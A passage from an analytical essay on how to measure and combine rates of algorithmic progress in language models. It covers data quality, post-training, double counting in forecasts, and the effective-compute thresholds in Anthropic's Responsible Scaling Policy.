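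Gundlach then makes a rough allowance for data, which raises the total from 30x to about 300x and the yearly rate to about 2.2x. The extra factor of ten comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. The reproduction matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, using fewer than 10 billion tokens, while the original probably used about 100 billion. For the largest GPT-2, the reduction in tokens was only 3x to 4x.

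Gundlach doubts that better text accounts for all of this saving in compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on its small corpus about ten times over, while the reproductions mostly use each page once and balance model size and amount of text better. OpenAI could have saved much of the same compute by collecting more text of the same quality and knowing how much to use. He suspects that better quality alone cut the compute needed by 2x to 4x over the period. The exercise made him more sceptical that most progress comes from better data, although he finds the claim more plausible for specialised tests such as FrontierMath.

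Patel and Han's 12x figure is hard to reconcile with that estimate, because the gain doesn't seem to come from avoiding repeated text. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has 9 billion. The two analyses seem to differ on the value of better pages, though both could be correct for the different benchmarks and corpora they use.

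Byrnes provides a third breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Karpathy's nanochat, a small model from early 2026, matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, or roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might divide up like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Yearly rate over seven years |
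|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x |
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.3x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x |
| Optimization for particular hardware | 2.5x | 1.14x |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes picked the others to check whether his general account of progress could fit the total, and he says he didn't examine them closely. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100x, or 1.9x a year. His rate for learning algorithms is very close to the 1.24x that Patel and Han measured for recipes, but the match adds little evidence because his rate is a guess.

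Gundlach divides a similar reduction differently. Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 in 2024 for $672, while the original cost up to $50,000. Gundlach attributes about 10x to hardware, 3x to using fewer operations, and the remaining factor of two or so to getting more out of each chip. His 3x includes both better text and less repetition, so he credits data with much less than Byrnes's 8x, although both reproductions used FineWeb-Edu. He warns that the prices and the number of passes through the original data could be wrong by a factor of four, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

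### Data that helps one test and not another

A new network design usually helps with most kinds of text, but a new corpus may raise scores on one benchmark and leave scores on another unchanged or even lower. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, and Patel and Han think that little of this carried over to multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The models trained on the Pile might well have scored higher on a programming benchmark.

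*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures how strong this effect can be. Its method, BETR, compares web pages with practice questions from a benchmark and keeps the pages most similar to those questions. The researchers trained more than 500 models with it and with rival methods. When they selected pages for a single benchmark, the model did very well on that benchmark and often badly on others. The models below all have 7 billion parameters and used the same amount of compute.

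| Pages selected to resemble | Score on HellaSwag | Score on MMLU | Score on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 |
| All ten benchmarks in the study | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 |

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. The model trained on the pages selected for HellaSwag scored barely higher than that. This corpus would look excellent judged by HellaSwag alone and nearly useless judged by MMLU alone.

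Even a corpus selected for all ten benchmarks helps them unequally. Training on it is equivalent to using 4.7x as much compute on unfiltered text on average, but the figure is 10.4x for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 1.8x for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The gains from Minerva's cleaner scientific text were also uneven. On 39 other benchmarks, models trained on the ten-benchmark corpus scored 44.2 on average, while models trained on pages selected for those 39 scored 46.4.

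Leaked test questions don't explain these results. The researchers matched pages to the benchmarks' practice questions, and removing pages that overlapped with the test questions changed the average score by only 0.2 points. A developer can therefore raise a benchmark score a lot with text that only resembles the benchmark, and the usual check for leaked questions won't detect this.

This study also partly supports Patel and Han's worry about scale. Its best filter keeps only the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP but the top 30% at 10²³, so larger models seem to need more variety. Yet its advantage over other filtering methods persisted from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, so good selection still saved compute on the larger models.

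The gain from data depends so much on the test that Q has no single value for a corpus. Millidge can therefore be right about benchmarks even though *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain up to 2023 to the Transformer. That paper measures progress by loss, and practice problems in mathematics do little to help a model predict ordinary text. For the same reason, the factor of 6.5 that its list of inventions doesn't explain is not an estimate of what better data has contributed.

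### Post-training data

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment for post-training that tests every combination of recipes and datasets from different years. Patel and Han left post-training out, although they think many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning.

The closest test for separating better data from better algorithms is *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples while varying the data. It examines the common belief that reinforcement learning teaches skills that carry over to new tasks, while fine-tuning on examples mostly teaches a model to memorise. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, from 42.7 to 50.9 on mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other kinds of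 reasoning.

Next they fine-tuned the same base model on written solutions to the same problems. With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, it did roughly as well as the reinforcement-learning model on mathematics but worse on the twelve other tests. This gap can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because reinforcement learning had also used more data, with eight attempts per problem. With about 39,000 correct solutions, fine-tuning nearly matched reinforcement learning. With about 138,000 solutions, most of them wrong, it did equally well, perhaps because wrong solutions still contain many correct steps. Fine-tuning on a mixture of sources then outperformed reinforcement learning.

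So it would have been a mistake to credit the original difference to a better algorithm, at least for this model. But reinforcement learning still mattered, because the best dataset could not have been made without it. In that dataset, 90% of the solutions came from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and only 10% from a larger Qwen model. Fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions alone gave worse results on the twelve other tests. A full account of the best dataset's cost would include training the model that generated most of it.

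The value of a dataset can also depend on the training that follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models repeatedly on a small set of examples gave better scores than fine-tuning them once on a more varied set. After reinforcement learning, however, the models that had seen the varied set were ahead by about 6%. If an estimator had measured Q right after fine-tuning, the better dataset would have looked worse.

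The gain from post-training also depends on the base model. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write practical instructions, applied the same post-training to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pre-training. Fine-tuning added 3 to 5 points at every stage. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the version 10% of the way through pre-training and 20.3 points to the finished one. The reinforcement learning method and data were the same each time, so neither can explain the larger gain.

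These results make it risky to apply Patel and Han's ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to post-training. Their corpora are text that any training recipe can use, whereas a practice environment is of little use without a method that can exploit it. The dependence on the test probably carries over, and may be stronger, because developers write post-training tasks with particular skills in mind. A proper experiment would start every run from the same base model, complete all the training stages before scoring, and include tests that resemble none of the practice tasks. It should also report the joint gain next to the separate ones. Until someone runs such an experiment, a forecaster can include better post-training data in A but has no good basis for dividing a gain such as the 10x from reasoning training between M and Q.

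## Put the rate into a forecast without double counting

Forecasters usually multiply the rate of algorithmic progress by growth in training compute, and sometimes also by a separate allowance for post-training. If more than one of these factors includes the same gain, the forecast double counts it, even if each rate is correct by itself.

### Anthropic's 35x a year

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was projected to grow, as much in one year as it did in an average two-year period between early 2018 and early 2024.

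Anthropic multiplied yearly rates of 4.2x for training compute, 2.8x for algorithmic efficiency and 3x for post-training enhancements to get about 35x per year. Over two years, that compounds to 35², or 1,225x, which Anthropic gives as roughly 1,000x. Anthropic kept the calculation in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025.

The first two rates come from Epoch AI, the 2.8x is Ho and colleagues' text-prediction estimate, and the 3x is Anthropic's informal estimate. Without the 3x, effective compute grows by about 12x a year, and everything calculated from the growth rate changes too.

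| | With the 3x for post-training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 35x | 12x |
| Software's share of logarithmic growth | 60% | 42% |
| Time for a millionfold rise | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| Two average years of growth in one | About 1,000x | About 140x |
| Software speed-up needed to reach that threshold | 2.7x | 3.4x |

Software's share is the sum of the logarithms of the software factors divided by the logarithm of the total, which is (ln 2.8 + ln 3) / ln 35.3 in the first column and ln 2.8 / ln 11.8 in the second. The number of years for a millionfold rise is ln 1,000,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

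The 2.7x in the last row comes from *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about version 2.0 of the policy, which already contained the 35x. If compute keeps growing at its usual pace, software has to provide all of the acceleration, so it must more than double its own rate to double the total. The required speed-up is 1 + 1/(software's share), so it rises when the share falls. If post-training gains are left out, software would have to improve 33x in the year instead of about 300x, but this is a larger acceleration because software's normal improvement would be 2.8x instead of 8.4x.

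Anthropic's three factors can be combined with little double counting for the period they describe. The 4.2x counts operations, the 2.8x measures how well models predict text, and the 3x is for gains that don't show up in text prediction. Post-training used so little compute in those years that it hardly matters whether the 4.2x includes it.

The size of the 3x is harder to defend. Over six years it compounds to about 730x, and the forum post suggests it may be too high. At 2x, effective compute would grow 24x a year and the threshold would be about 550x. The 3x also describes a period before reasoning models, so it may no longer hold in 2026.

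Anyone checking whether a model has crossed the threshold also has to count the same kinds of gains that were counted when it was set. Elsewhere in version 2.1, Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a *pretrained* model and planned to track it during pre-training. It measured improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A model was due for full testing after a 4x rise in effective compute or six months' worth of these other improvements.

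On the pre-training measure, an ordinary year would show growth of 11.8x. If Anthropic had compared that measure with the 1,000x threshold, progress would have had to be 2.8 times as fast as usual to cross it (ln 1,000 / ln 11.8), although the policy was meant to catch a doubling of the usual pace.

### What replaced the 1,000x threshold

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the numbers and made the threshold a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might refer to researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities.

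In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is double the rate of progress expected without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x a year, so baseline growth is 9x a year and doubling the rate of progress means growth of 81x a year.

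Versions 3.2 and 3.3 did not change this threshold. Anthropic added a second comparison in version 3.4 (July 2026). Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models.

The 81x figure is an illustration with no separate factor for post-training, so the change from 1,000x to 81x doesn't show that the bar is lower. The new baseline matters more. Progress on Epoch AI's index of capabilities sped up in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, which is already close to the doubling in version 2.1. The most likely causes, reasoning training and heavier spending on reinforcement learning, didn't require AI to automate research.

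A forecaster who counted post-training gains against the 2018–2024 baseline could therefore have come close to declaring the threshold crossed because people had found a good training method. The index doesn't directly measure effective compute. Under version 3.4, the forecaster could use 15 points a year as the baseline if that rate lasted for three generations, and a doubling would then mean about 30 points a year.

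### Hardware gains counted twice

Dario Amodei's guess that algorithmic progress is about 4x a year shows how a rate can overlap with growth in compute. In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same result for less money. A 2x multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that labs regularly find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x.

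Amodei's examples include changes to the network's design and better ways of running it on the same chips. He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. In 2020 his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68x a year. He thinks the rate has probably risen a lot since, and notes that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware.

Byrnes finds 4x a year hard to believe, because over seven years it would compound to about 16,000x. He suspects that some of the 4x comes from double counting and gives two examples.

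In the first, a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity. It doubles its number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40%. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%. This raises output 1.5x, so the laboratory could reasonably call it a 1.5x compute multiplier. But from start to finish, the operations it can perform have only doubled. A forecaster who puts the doubling in C and the 1.5x in A will get growth of 3x.

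A forecaster can count this case correctly in two ways. If C is the number of operations actually performed, C grows 2x and A doesn't change. If C is the number of operations the new chips would have performed at 40% utilization, C grows 1.33x and the engineers' 1.5x belongs in A.

In the second example, chips can do lower-precision arithmetic more cheaply. Engineers adapt the training so that the model loses little performance, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The chips' specifications show more operations per dollar, so a forecaster's figure for compute will probably include the gain. Counting it again in A would turn a 1.3x gain into about 1.7x.

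Double counting can also hide the upper limit on this kind of optimization. If the laboratory expanded every year and its engineers recovered the same 1.5x each time, it could record a total gain of 17x over seven years and still end at 60% utilization.

The mechanism is real, but it may not explain Amodei's figure. Byrnes is guessing at how Amodei counts, and he admits that he has never trained a language model. The 16,000x also assumes 4x progress every year for seven years. If the annual rate instead rose smoothly from 1.68x in 2020 to 4x in 2025, the total for those five years would be about 120x, less than the 170x from a steady 2.8x. Byrnes considered a similar reading and rejected it as too generous. He thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000x over the seven years.

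Another possible explanation is that Amodei's examples are in dollars, while Ho and colleagues measure savings in operations. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips deliver about 30% more operations per dollar each year. At that rate, if training compute grows 4.2x a year, spending grows 3.23x. Efficiency growth of 2.8x a year per operation becomes 2.8 × 1.3, or 3.64x, per dollar.

| Units | Growth in C | Growth in A | Growth in effective compute |
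|---|---|---|---|
| Both in operations | 4.2x | 2.8x | 11.8x |
| Both in dollars | 3.23x | 3.64x | 11.8x |
| C in operations, A in dollars | 4.2x | 3.64x | 15.3x |

The bottom row counts cheaper hardware twice. The 3.64x is fairly close to 4x, so Amodei may disagree with Ho and colleagues less than their numbers suggest, although he gives no breakdown that would confirm this. If his rate is in dollars, a forecaster can multiply it by growth in spending but not by growth in operations.

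### Post-training gains counted twice

A rate based on benchmark scores, such as the main estimate of 6x a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, already includes post-training. If a forecaster multiplies that rate by Anthropic's 3x to account for post-training, the forecast counts those gains twice and puts software progress at 18x a year. With compute growing 4.2x a year, effective compute then grows 76x a year instead of 25x, and after three years the total is about 430,000x instead of 16,000x.

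The 3x allowance should be used with a rate measured by text prediction, such as the 2.8x that Anthropic used. Even then, the forecaster has to check that the allowance doesn't include gains from better pre-training data, which also improves text prediction and would be counted twice.

A less obvious overlap involves the compute used for reinforcement learning. Most benchmark-based rates count only pre-training compute, so A includes the gain from extra reinforcement learning. Suppose A grows 6x a year, pre-training compute grows 3x, and total training compute grows 4.2x because reinforcement learning is expanding faster. Effective compute grows 6 × 3, or 18x. A forecaster who multiplies 6x by 4.2x gets about 25x, which counts the additional reinforcement learning twice, once as compute and once through its effect on benchmark scores. To use total compute, the forecaster would first have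 to lower A's growth to 18 / 4.2, or about 4.3x.

Some forecasts don't need A. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that trend already reflects more compute, better methods and post-training. Suppose a forecaster extends the trend and then adds a 10x gain in effective compute for reasoning training. If the horizon responds to compute as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, that gain makes it about 2.8 times as long, which is one and a half doublings. The forecast date then comes out ten or eleven months too early. An adjustment would make sense for a new method that the data don't yet reflect, but reasoning models have been part of the trend since 2024.

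### Rates in models of self-accelerating research

In models of self-accelerating research, A is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research effort up to a given date and r is the returns parameter. In terms of growth rates,

r = (growth of ln A) / (growth of ln R)

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so yearly research effort doubles too. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one. With twice the effort each year, that doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, later ones take the following times.

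| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% longer | 38 months |
| 1 | The same | 6 months |
| 1.26 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months |

The same history of research effort can produce both the top row, where efficiency grows 3x a year, and the bottom row, where it grows 10x a year. Counting post-training gains could therefore change a forecast from slowing to accelerating progress.

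Anson Ho has suggested that faster software progress could raise r several-fold. If research effort is unchanged, that would require a rate well above his best guess of 10x a year. Tripling r means going from 3x a year to 27x (3 cubed), and even 60x would multiply r by only 3.7. Forethought's more cautious allowance for post-training raised the yearly rate from 2.8x to 4x, which increases r by 35%.

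If the definition of progress gets wider, however, the definition of research effort should too. When A includes reasoning training, R has to include the people who developed it, the experiments they ran and the experts who wrote practice problems. The table below shows how r depends on both rates.

| Yearly growth in cumulative research effort | r if A grows 3x a year | r if A grows 10x a year |
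|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 5x | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 10x | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Suppose pre-training research effort and pre-training efficiency both grew 3x a year, so r was 1. Post-training research started from almost nothing and grew faster, which brought growth in total effort to 5x a year. If total efficiency grew 10x a year, r for the total would be 1.4. Comparing that 10x with growth in pre-training effort alone would give 2.1, because it would count the new post-training researchers' work as higher returns to pre-training research.

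Accounting for scale dependence lowers r. Replacing Forethought's pre-training rate of 3.5x a year with its fixed-compute rate of 1.9x would roughly halve r, nearly cancelling the 2.1x increase from using a rate of 10x a year instead of 3x. But Forethought's figures exclude reasoning training, so forecasters can't assume that the two corrections cancel out.

For this purpose A should also include only gains at equal run-time compute, unless the forecaster separately subtracts the copies lost to longer thinking.

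### Boundaries in recent forecasts

Three publications from 2026 show how easily people can lose track of what a rate covers when they reuse it. The range of 2x to 6x a year in *International AI Safety Report 2026* may leave out post-training. If it does, a forecaster using Anthropic's allowance for post-training should multiply it by 3, which gives 6x to 18x. If the range already includes post-training, the forecaster should use it unchanged. A forecaster who treats 2x to 6x as the rate for all software progress will probably underestimate that progress.

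*From AGI to ASI* lists yearly savings of 3x for running models and 3x to 6x for training them. These overlap because a smaller model that matches a larger one takes less compute both to train and to run. If developers halve a model's size and train it on the same amount of text without losing performance, training compute and compute per token both fall by half. Multiplying the two savings would count one twofold improvement as fourfold. The training rate suits a forecast of who can build a model, and the running rate suits a forecast of how many copies a stock of chips can support.

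Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* needs the rate at which running models becomes more efficient, but only one of the four estimates he pools, the 3.22x based on prices, measures this. The other three leave out post-training. They agree fairly well with the 3.22x, but because they measure something different, the agreement is weak evidence that either kind of rate is right for his model. His result depends so heavily on this rate that using the wrong kind could matter more than errors in his other inputs.

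### What to report

Forecasters can reuse a rate safely if its author reports the items in the left-hand column below. The right-hand column applies the list to Anthropic's 35x.

| Item | Anthropic's 35x |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and whether the rate is for catch-up or frontier progress | A threshold for accelerating research; frontier progress |
| Period | Early 2018 to early 2024, although the 2.8x uses data from 2012 to 2023 |
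| Measure of performance | Text prediction for the 2.8x; none for the 3x |
| Gains included in A | Pre-training methods and data, plus post-training enhancements |
| Compute included in C, its unit and its growth | Training compute of frontier models, in operations, growing 4.2x a year |
| Whether the post-training gain is net of its own compute | Not stated, but the difference was small at the time |
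| Run-time budget, tools and scaffolds | Not stated |
| Growth in research effort, if the rate will be used to estimate r | Not needed for this threshold |
| Uncertainty | No interval; Anthropic calls the 3x informal |
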